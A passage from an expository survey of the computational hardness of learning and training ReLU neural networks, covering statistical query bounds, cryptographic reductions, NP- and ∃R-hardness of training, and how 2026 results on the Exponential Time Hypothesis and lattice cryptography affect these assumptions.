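| Mixed signs | Arbitrary | Between $n^{\Omega(q)}$ and $(nq/\varepsilon)^{O(q)}$ |
| Mixed signs | Linearly independent | Polynomial, but rising as the vectors approach dependence |
| Positive | Arbitrary | Polynomial in $n$, $q$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |

For mixed signs and arbitrary weight vectors, the upper and lower bounds differ only in the constant in the exponent and the dependence on $q$ and $\varepsilon$.

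### Queries that transform the label

A correlational bound does not rule out algorithms that use the labels in other ways. This matters when labels are real numbers, which can carry more information than a sign.

Suppose the target $y$ is the product of ten of 1,000 Gaussian inputs. Different sets of ten again give uncorrelated targets, so a learner limited to correlational queries has the same $2.6\times10^{23}$ possibilities to distinguish. But $\log|y|$ is the sum of the ten terms $\log|x_i|$. Its correlation is 0.32 with each of these terms and 0 with the logarithms of the other inputs. With 2,000 examples, the random error in each estimated correlation is only about 0.02, so the ten relevant inputs are easy to identify. Goel and colleagues cite general algorithms of this kind for Hermite polynomials.

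They also prove a bound for all statistical queries in a setting where no such transformation exists. Each label is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, with mean equal to the tanh of a one-hidden-layer network's output. Finding a classifier that beats guessing by a polynomially small margin then requires $n^{\Omega(\log q)}$ queries at polynomial tolerance. The argument depends on the labels being random.

Vempala and Wilmes had pointed out what seemed to be a general obstacle to such bounds when there is no noise. If any two possible targets agree on a random input with probability zero, one example identifies the target. The learner can then number the targets and use one query to ask for each binary digit of the number of the target that matches $(x,y)$. For $2.6\times10^{23}$ targets, this takes 78 queries. Evaluating the query function means searching through all the targets, but in the statistical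 query model only the number of queries and their tolerance matter. Networks hidden in different planes agree on a random input with probability zero, so their hardness does not extend to all statistical queries.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) avoid this obstacle by using targets that often agree. They start from parities, which are hard for all statistical queries, and build on Daniely and Vardi's method for converting bits into Gaussian inputs. Each random bit sets the sign of an input and a fresh random number sets its size, so the resulting input $z$ is exactly Gaussian.

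The parity of the signs jumps whenever an input crosses zero, which a ReLU network with moderate weights cannot reproduce. Daniely and Vardi replace each sign by a steep ramp. They also subtract a penalty $b(z)$ that is at least 1 whenever some input lies on its ramp. If the parity $f$ takes the values 0 and 1, the new target is

$$\max\big(0,\;f(\mathrm{ramp}(z))-b(z)\big).$$

Wherever a ramp differs from the true sign, the penalty $b(z)$ forces the output to zero. A learner with bit examples can therefore compute the correct label, $\max(0,\,y-b(z))$, without knowing the parity, so an efficient algorithm for learning the network would also learn parities efficiently. All the targets output zero where a ramp differs from the sign, so any two of them agree with positive probability.

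This version has three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues remove one by using the fact that a parity depends only on how many bits are 1. Removing it makes the network slightly larger than polynomial in the length of the parity, so they add irrelevant inputs until the network's size is polynomial in the total input length. This is possible because parities are exponentially hard.

Learning polynomial-size ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs takes superpolynomially many statistical queries, unless the tolerance is smaller than every inverse polynomial. The theorem applies to learners that must reach a squared error below some inverse polynomial in $n$, and it does not establish hardness for a constant error. The bound covers gradients of other losses, label transformations and tensor methods, and it extends to many other symmetric distributions with independent inputs.

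The hardness result does not contradict an earlier algorithm that learns bias-free ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in $n$, because that algorithm's running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and the hard networks have biases and grow with $n$. For one hidden layer, the noise-free bounds that Chen and colleagues list cover only correlational queries. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn these networks when the labels have a little Gaussian noise.

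### Convolutional networks and other symmetries

Convolution is not enough to avoid these limits. Kiani and colleagues consider networks that average a fully connected one over all cyclic shifts of the input, in which numbers pushed off one end reappear at the other. If $F$ is a network with one hidden layer, the convolutional network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}F(\text{$x$ shifted by $s$ places}).$$

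$F$ is the network in an unknown plane with alternating output weights and a number of neurons proportional to $n$. Each neuron of $F$ becomes a filter that the convolutional network applies at all $n$ positions, so the weights are shared as usual.

The shifted copies of one plane could resemble those of another, which would make the targets correlated. Kiani and colleagues show that enough planes remain even when all these copies must be nearly perpendicular. This requirement reduces the number of targets by at most a factor of about $n^2$, which is small compared with an exponential. Learning the targets to a small constant error still takes either exponentially many correlational queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

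A simpler case shows how little a small group of symmetries can help. Kiani and colleagues prove that learning yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits that do not change under cyclic shifts takes at least $\tau^22^{n-1}/n$ statistical queries. At $n=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, this is $6\times10^{21}$, while the same formula without the symmetry gives $6\times10^{23}$. If reordering the bits in any way leaves the functions unchanged, they depend only on the number of 1s, and the bound falls to order $\sqrt n$.

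Graph neural networks, whose outputs do not depend on how the nodes of a graph are numbered, have similar limits. One of the paper's hard targets counts the nodes whose number of connections is on an unknown list and outputs whether that count is odd. Because these targets have yes-or-no labels, the bound covers all statistical queries. It grows exponentially in a power of the number of nodes.

The positive theorems on convolutional networks are consistent with these hardness results because they impose conditions that the hard targets violate. Brutzkus and Globerson's teacher has a single filter and equal positive output weights, so its terms cannot cancel. Zhong and colleagues allow several filters, but they add the filters' outputs with equal weights and require the filters to be far from linearly dependent. The hard networks have filters that all lie in one plane and output weights of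 both signs.

The hard networks also lack small receptive fields, since each filter covers the whole input. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's guarantee covers arbitrary patterns, including parities, because a patch of $\log_2 n$ bits has only $n$ possible contents. If the plane were hidden in a patch of that length, there would be too few possible planes for a bound exponential in $n$. Sharing weights across positions does not limit the patch size.

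Kiani and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on one of their hard targets with 50 inputs. It fitted 500 training examples but did not predict new ones. This agrees with the theorem, but with so few examples it is hard to tell whether the network failed because it had too little data or because the training method doesn't work on this target.

### Small batches and fine precision

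The statistical query model assumes that gradient descent uses only averages of limited precision. Stochastic gradient descent on single examples does not fit this assumption. Abbe and Sandon prove that, with a suitable network and suitable initial weights, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy.

The network is in effect a computer. Its initial weights encode the learning algorithm as a circuit, and the gradient updates write to its memory. To learn parities, for example, it can simulate Gaussian elimination. The designer does not need to know the target, and one network can cover every problem learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time. The construction also tolerates inverse-polynomially small errors in the weight updates.

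*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the power of stochastic gradient descent depends on the batch size $b$ and the precision $\rho$ to which gradients are rounded. If $b\rho<\tfrac18$, stochastic gradient descent on a specially built network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm. If $b$ is well above $\log(n)/\rho^2$, stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than a statistical query algorithm.

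An average of $b$ yes-or-no values is always a multiple of $1/b$, so a gradient with precision finer than $1/b$ reveals the exact number of yes values. Abbe and colleagues show how to reconstruct a single example from a series of such averages. Coarser rounding hides the contribution of any one example.

With gradients between $-1$ and $1$ and ten bits of precision, the imitation works for batches of up to 127 examples. For 1,000 input bits, the limit to statistical queries applies to batches well above seven million, and the theorems don't cover batch sizes in between. For the imitation to work with full-batch gradient descent on $m$ examples, the precision must be finer than $1/(8m)$, which takes only 13 bits for 1,000 examples. With 24 bits, as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same condition allows batches of about two million.

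Realistic batch sizes and precision therefore do not by themselves limit gradient descent to statistical queries. No one can expect an unconditional lower bound that covers single-example training of every network either, because, as Goel and colleagues point out, such a bound would prove that P differs from NP.

But the imitation depends on initial weights chosen to run another algorithm, and none of these theorems shows that a randomly initialized network would learn Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon also prove a negative result for single-example training with Gaussian noise added to the initial weights and to every step. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and the step size shrinks while the number of steps grows in proportion, the accuracy on long random parities approaches ½. The required noise is much smaller than the gradient steps.

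Dandi and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can still avoid some of the correlational bounds by reusing a batch, which lets gradient descent transform the labels. This does not help with parities, because their labels take only two values.

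## Fully connected networks that no efficient algorithm can learn

Gradient descent cannot learn parities efficiently, but Gaussian elimination can, so parities can't be used to rule out every efficient algorithm. That requires functions whose secrets are harder to recover from examples, such as those designed for cryptography. If a small network can compute one of these functions, any efficient algorithm that learns to predict the network's output also breaks the cryptography.

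This argument applies even to learners that may return any program that predicts well, including a much larger network, whereas Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns finding weights for one prescribed network. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, explain that this freedom makes it very difficult to derive hardness of learning from NP-complete problems. All known results instead rely on assumptions from cryptography or on the assumed difficulty of typical random instances of a problem, so they are conditional, unlike the statistical query bounds.

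### Learning to decrypt

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore produce unlimited training data by encrypting random bits. The encrypted text is the input, the bit is the label, and the decryption function is the target. A learner that predicts the labels of new inputs has learned to decrypt without the key.

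*Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2006) applied this idea to two cryptosystems by Regev. A halfspace is everything on one side of a plane, and an intersection of halfspaces is the region on the correct side of several planes. A small network can compute whether a binary input is in such a region. One ReLU neuron per plane measures how far the input is on the wrong side, and the output neuron computes $\max(0, 1 - s)$, where $s$ is the sum of those measurements. With integer weights, each plane that has the input on its wrong side adds at least 1 to $s$, so the output is 1 inside the region and 0 outside.

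Klivans and Sherstov proved that a polynomial-time learner for intersections of $n^\varepsilon$ halfspaces in $n$ dimensions, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, would solve a well-studied lattice problem that no known algorithm solves in polynomial time. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some vectors. The problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector, given that this vector is shorter than every non-parallel one by a factor of about $n^{1.5}$.

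Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz later reduced the number of halfspaces needed for hardness to any number that grows faster than $\log n$, under a different assumption. Much less is known about a fixed number of halfspaces. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody has a polynomial-time learner even for two. Blum and Rivest proved that finding two halfspaces that fit the data is NP-complete, but this does not rule out predicting the labels with some other program.

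### A secret in the weights

Daniely and Vardi lowered the number of hidden neurons to any number that grows with $n$, however slowly. They start from a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random secret into a longer string of bits that looks random. Their generator, which Goldreich proposed, has three parts:

- a secret $x$ of $n$ bits,
- a public list of tuples $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each naming $k$ random positions in the secret,
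- a public rule $P$ that turns $k$ bits into one.

The $i$th output bit is $P(x_{S_i})$, the rule applied to the secret bits at the positions in $S_i$. The generator is local because $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows. The assumption is that for every $s > 1$ there are some $k$ and $P$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish $n^s$ output bits from random ones. This means that the probability of any such algorithm answering "generator" differs by at most ⅓ between the two cases.

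The reduction uses the positions as the network's input and puts the secret in its weights. It encodes a tuple of positions as $k$ blocks of $n$ bits each. The $j$th block is all 1s except for a 0 at the position given by the tuple's $j$th entry.

Take the secret $1001$ and let $P$ be the exclusive-or of two bits, which is far too simple to be secure but shows the construction. The pair (1, 3) becomes the input $0111\;1101$. Its label is 1, since the first secret bit is 1 and the third is 0. The network has one hidden neuron for each pattern on which $P$ outputs 1, here $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The neuron for $(1,0)$ is connected to the positions in the first block where the secret is 0, and to those in the second block where the secret is 1. If all four of these input bits are 1, neither block points to a wrong secret bit. The neuron computes

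$$\max\big(0,\; 3\cdot(\text{sum of its input bits}) - 3\cdot 4 + 2\big).$$

For the pair (1, 3) this is 2, and the neuron for $(0,1)$ outputs 0. For the pair (1, 4), both secret bits are 1, so the label is 0 and neither neuron is active. A tuple's secret bits match only one pattern, so at most one neuron is active, and output weights of ½ give the correct label.

Now suppose an efficient learner exists for such networks. Given a list of tuples with bits attached, an attacker trains the learner on part of the list and tests its predictions on the rest. If the bits come from the generator, a small network fits them exactly and the learner reaches a low error. If the bits are random, the training examples don't help predict the others, and the expected squared error is at least ¼. The attacker can therefore use the test error to distinguish the two cases, which contradicts the assumption that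 the generator is pseudorandom.

The learner may need many examples, say $n^3$, so the attacker needs a generator with more than $n^3$ output bits. This may require a larger $k$, but $k$ still does not depend on $n$. The network has at most $2^k$ hidden neurons, a constant that any unbounded function of $n$ eventually exceeds.

The bound on the number of neurons is constant but can be very large. Applebaum and Lovett proposed a concrete rule, the exclusive-or of $a$ bits and the majority of $b$ others, and conjectured that it is secure for $a \ge 5s$ and $b > 36s$. With $s = 2$, this gives $k = 83$ and a bound of about $10^{25}$ neurons. The theorem is about growth rates and does not show that any network of practical size is hard to learn.

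Daniely and Vardi use a more economical construction based on this rule for networks with a fixed number $q$ of hidden neurons, and prove that learning these networks takes time at least of order $n^{\beta q}$. If the conjecture is right, $\beta$ can be 1/21, so learning a network with 210 hidden neurons takes time at least of order $n^{10}$.

### Natural inputs

The inputs in this reduction are all valid encodings, which are a tiny fraction of all bit strings. Daniely and Vardi extend the reduction to inputs made of independent random bits that are 0 with probability about $1/n$. A block of $n$ such bits contains exactly one 0 with probability about $1/e$, so all $k$ blocks are valid with probability about $e^{-k}$, which does not shrink with $n$. The attacker draws random bits and replaces them with the next tuple from the list whenever they form a valid encoding. All other inputs get the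 same label. Replacing one random tuple with another does not change the distribution, so the learner's inputs are still distributed as independent random bits.

A similar construction works for Gaussian inputs. A number counts as 0 if it falls below a threshold, chosen so that a standard Gaussian variable falls below it with probability $1/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the threshold is about $-3.1$. The network applies this threshold with the same steep ramps and penalty used to extend the parity construction to Gaussian inputs. The resulting networks have three layers of ReLU neurons, counting the output neuron.

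Chen and colleagues, who proved the statistical query bound for two hidden layers, also reduced the depth of the cryptographic result to two hidden layers. They used a function that is hard to learn from statistical queries and that cryptographers believe is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn. Parities were not enough, because an algorithm that reads individual examples can learn the networks built from them. The algorithm discards inputs that lie on a ramp, reads the bits from the signs of the remaining inputs, and applies Gaussian elimination.

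The function comes from learning with rounding. The secret $w$ and the input $x$ are lists of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and $Q-1$. The label is $w \cdot x$ modulo $Q$, rounded to one of $R$ evenly spaced levels. With $Q = 16$, $R = 4$, $w = (3,5)$ and $x = (2,7)$, the product is 41, which is 9 modulo 16, and the rounded label is ½. Without rounding, each example would be a linear equation and elimination would find the secret, but rounding hides the low-order digits.

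A network with one hidden layer can compute this label. The label depends only on $w\cdot x$, which is a whole number between 0 and $Q^2n$, and a hidden layer of order $Q^2n$ ReLU neurons can reproduce any function of such a number. Chen and colleagues conclude that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on uniformly random bits, and that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs.

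Assuming that learning with rounding is hard is less standard than assuming the same of learning with errors, a related problem in which small random errors replace the rounding. Regev showed that learning with errors is as hard as certain lattice problems in the worst case, but known proofs transfer this hardness to learning with rounding only when the number of examples is small compared with $Q$. Chen and colleagues need hardness when $Q$ is polynomial and the number of examples is any polynomial, which is a separate conjecture. For Gaussian inputs, they also need the problem to take slightly more than polynomial time, because their networks are slightly larger than polynomial before padding.

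For networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, cryptographic hardness is known only when the labels are noisy. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* assumes that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard. It first shows that a single neuron with a periodic activation is hard to learn, then that a hidden layer of ReLU neurons is too. Inverse-polynomial noise is enough for the proof. Some noise matters for this kind of target because lattice algorithms can solve related problems when the labels are almost exact.

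Sufficiently deep networks can be hard to learn even for a more powerful learner that can choose its inputs. Chen and colleagues show this using pseudorandom functions, which look random even to an efficient algorithm that can query their value at any input. Constant-depth circuits can compute such functions under either the learning with errors assumption or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a classical assumption used in key exchange. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn from queries, even to within a small constant error. The query algorithm described earlier learns any network with one hidden layer in polynomial time.

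### Random weights do not help if inputs are arbitrary

An adversary chooses the weights in all these reductions, and trained networks probably have less peculiar weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) shows that networks with typical weights are still hard to learn unless the inputs are also restricted.

Their network has on the order of $\log^2 n$ ReLU neurons, and it sums their outputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights are random, for example independent Gaussians. The input distribution is arbitrary and may depend on the weights.

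The proof disguises a hard network as a random one. Let the columns of $W$ be the hidden weight vectors, and let $M$ be an invertible matrix. Then

$$W^\top x = (MW)^\top x', \qquad x' = (M^\top)^{-1}x.$$

Replacing every input $x$ by $x'$ therefore turns examples of the network $W$ into examples of the network $MW$, with the same labels. Daniely and Vardi choose hard networks whose non-zero weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, and build $M$ from random diagonal blocks. Each entry of $MW$ is then a random number multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$. If the random numbers have a symmetric distribution, this multiplication doesn't change their distribution, and $MW$ is a random matrix. An algorithm that learned most random networks would therefore also learn the original hard ones.

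Therefore, no property shared by at least 90% of these random weight matrices can make learning easy for every input distribution. In particular, assuming linearly independent weight vectors is not enough.

The same method shows that a convolutional network with non-overlapping patches and a clipped sum can be hard to learn on some inputs, even when its single filter is random. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent learns a similar network from Gaussian inputs, so their guarantee depends heavily on the inputs.

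These results assume that random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute. Such a formula is a list of constraints on $n$ bits, each requiring at least one of $K$ randomly chosen bits or their negations to be true. Specifically, they assume that for every $d$ there is a $K$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random formulas with $n^d$ constraints from satisfiable ones. More constraints make the task easier, and the best polynomial-time algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about $n^{K/2}$ constraints for even $K \ge 4$, which is $n^5$ for $K = 10$.

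### Perturbed weights at depth three

Restricting only the inputs or only the weights is therefore not enough. Restricting both works for networks with one hidden layer. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm learns any such teacher when the inputs are Gaussian and the weight vectors are not close to linearly dependent. The algorithm also succeeds in smoothed analysis, where an adversary chooses the network and random noise then slightly perturbs every weight and bias, because the noise makes the condition on the weights hold with high probability. The running time may be polynomial in the inverse of the noise size.

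Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) prove in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that the same conditions are not enough to make networks with three ReLU layers efficiently learnable, assuming local pseudorandom generators exist. The proof is difficult because the attacker has to label examples exactly as the perturbed network would, without knowing the secret part of its weights.

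The construction has a safety margin against noise. In the unperturbed network, certain key neurons each receive a total input of at most $-1$ or at least 2. The output neuron has a bias of 1 and subtracts the outputs of the key neurons. With high probability, the noise changes each key neuron's total input by at most ½ and each weight by at most 0.1.

| Generator's bit | Inputs to the key neurons after the noise | Network's output |
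|---|---|---|
| 0 | All at most $-0.5$ | The output neuron's perturbed bias |
| 1 | At least one is 1.5 or more | 0 |

In the first case the key neurons all output 0, so their weights do not affect the network's output. In the second case the output neuron receives at most $1.1 - 0.9\times1.5 = -0.25$, so its ReLU returns 0. The attacker draws the noise on the output bias, so it knows the correct label in both cases. A few inputs fall close to the threshold that separates 0s from 1s. The neurons that handle these inputs do not depend on the secret, so the attacker can compute their outputs directly.

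As a corollary, three-layer networks remain hard to learn even if the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least an inverse polynomial, so well-conditioned weights alone do not make deep networks efficiently learnable. Tang and colleagues' algorithm for well-conditioned deep networks does not contradict this, because it chooses its own inputs and requires a different activation and non-negative weights after the first layer.

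The noise in the theorem is small. Daniely and colleagues leave open what happens when it is large, including whether an efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks with entirely random weights from Gaussian inputs.

### Hard, learnable and open cases

Papers count layers differently, so the table counts every layer that applies a ReLU, including the output neuron if it has a ReLU. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the assumption in the last column is true. The Gaussian and uniform inputs have independent coordinates.

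| ReLU layers | Inputs | Weights | Status | Assumption or algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Hard | Local generators |
| 1 | Uniform bits | Arbitrary | Hard | Learning with rounding |
| 1 | Gaussian, noisy labels | Arbitrary | Hard | Continuous learning with errors |
| 1 | Gaussian | Arbitrary | Open | – |
| 1 | Gaussian | Positive output weights, no biases | Learnable | Diakonikolas and colleagues |
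| 1 | Gaussian | Well conditioned or perturbed | Learnable | Awasthi and colleagues |
| 2 | Arbitrary | Random | Hard | Random $K$-SAT |
| 2 | Random bits plus Gaussian noise | Perturbed | Hard | Local generators |
| 2 | Gaussian | Arbitrary | Hard | Learning with rounding |
| 2 | Gaussian | Well conditioned or perturbed | Open | – |
| 3 | Gaussian | Well conditioned or perturbed | Hard | Local generators |

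The table assumes that a network generates the labels, apart from a little noise in one row. If the labels can be arbitrary and the goal is to do nearly as well as the best network, learning can be intractable even for a single neuron. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study a threshold neuron without a bias. Assuming that learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate within $1/(\log n)^{1/2+c}$ of the best such neuron, for any $c > 0$.

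### Finding the best weights for a given data set

Fitting a fixed list of examples with a network of prescribed size is a separate problem, because there is no distribution and the algorithm must return weights for that network. Blum and Rivest's proof uses inputs whose dimension grows with the problem size, so it leaves open whether low-dimensional data are easier to fit.

Training is easier if the input dimension and the network are both small. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, find the best weights for one hidden layer by exhaustive search. Each ReLU neuron divides the $m$ examples into those that activate it and those that do not. A hyperplane in $n$ dimensions can divide them in only about $m^n$ ways. Once the division is fixed for every neuron, the remaining problem is convex. With $q$ neurons, the search takes time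 of order $2^q m^{nq}$, up to polynomial factors, which is polynomial in $m$ if $n$ and $q$ are fixed. For 100 examples in two dimensions and five neurons, $2^q m^{nq}$ is already about $3\times10^{21}$.

Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training one hidden layer of ReLU neurons is NP-hard even for inputs with two coordinates, if the number of neurons may grow. They also showed that even with four neurons, the exponent of $m$ in the running time must depend on the dimension, unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding cliques in graphs is false. If the network must compute a convex function, the exponent need not depend on the dimension or the number of neurons, although the running time has a separate factor that can grow very quickly with both.

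Networks with several outputs are even harder to train. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (2022), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. They show that deciding whether such a network can fit the data is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. This makes the problem complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

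One reason for the extra difficulty is that the best weights can be irrational even when all the data are rational. Writing them down exactly may require roots of polynomials of arbitrarily high degree, so they can't serve as the short, easily checked solution that usually proves a problem is in NP. Limiting the weights to finite precision removes this obstacle, and Doron-Arad and Mossel showed that the decision problem is then NP-complete.

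The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that deciding statements of the form "there exist real numbers such that for all real numbers ..." is in the counting hierarchy. This class is contained in the previous upper bound, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Statements with only "there exist" are a special case, so the result also covers exact training, but it gives no polynomial-time algorithm.

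### Bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An NP-hard problem probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but NP-hardness alone does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To get more specific lower bounds, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying constraints on three bits each, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

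OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, the new algorithm solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only slightly more slowly. With a hidden constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is still about $0.97n$ for a million variables.

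At least two sets of bounds on training relied on the hypothesis. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, used it to show that exhaustive search is essentially optimal in its dependence on the input dimension. Goel, Klivans and colleagues gave an algorithm that fits ReLU neurons in time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, and argued that exponential dependence on the accuracy is unavoidable for algorithms that must return such a network. Some of their lower bounds use a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now also known to be false.

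Their other bounds assume that dense subgraphs can't be found in less than exponential time. The new algorithm also refutes this hypothesis for graphs with a bounded number of edges per vertex, because a 3-SAT formula with order $N$ variables can encode whether such a graph on $N$ vertices contains a dense enough subgraph of a given size.

These bounds are no longer supported, but no one has shown them to be false. Their proofs turn a fast training algorithm into a fast satisfiability algorithm, which is no longer a contradiction because a fast enough satisfiability algorithm exists. The proofs do not turn a satisfiability algorithm into a training algorithm, so the new algorithm does not speed up training. Exhaustive search over the neurons' divisions may still be close to optimal, but showing this would require a new argument.

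The new algorithm doesn't affect NP-hardness, which rules out polynomial-time training unless P equals NP, because the algorithm takes more than polynomial time. Froese and Hertrich's result for four neurons also relies on a conjecture about cliques that is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the conjecture can be true even if the hypothesis is false.

For a similar reason, the new algorithm does not refute the assumptions behind hardness of learning, even though it applies directly to two of them. Each output bit of a local generator constrains $k$ of the $n$ secret bits, so an attacker can write the search for the secret as a $k$-SAT formula with $n$ variables. Random $K$-SAT is already in this form. The algorithm therefore attacks both problems faster than a search through all $2^n$ possibilities. But both assumptions rule out only polynomial-time attacks, and the algorithm's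 running time exceeds $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for large $n$.

Huang and Juba's assumption is stronger because it also rules out superpolynomial attacks that run in time $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is now the length of the secret in learning with errors. The new algorithm is slower than that, so it does not contradict this assumption either.

### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point, is hard to approximate even within a polynomial factor. This is evidence that the problem is difficult, so it does not weaken any assumption about lattices.

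But it does not prove that learning with errors is hard. The lattice problems behind learning with errors allow larger approximation factors, such as the $n^{1.5}$ in Klivans and Sherstov's theorem. For factors above about $\sqrt n$, NP-hardness would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false. The hardness of learning with errors therefore remains a separate assumption.

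As of October 7, no title in OpenAI's collection of theoretical computer science mentions learning with errors or local generators. One entry is about the thresholds at which random formulas stop being satisfiable, which is a different question from how quickly an algorithm can refute them.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Two of these standards, for key exchange and digital signatures, rely on a structured version of learning with errors. This is indirect evidence that the discoveries do not include a practical attack on learning with errors, but it is not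 evidence about local generators or random $K$-SAT, which the standards do not use.

The Diffie–Hellman assumption is less certain, since it belongs to the older cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If it failed, the proof that networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn from queries would lose its basis. Chen and colleagues' alternative proof from learning with errors would still apply, but only at some larger, unspecified constant depth.
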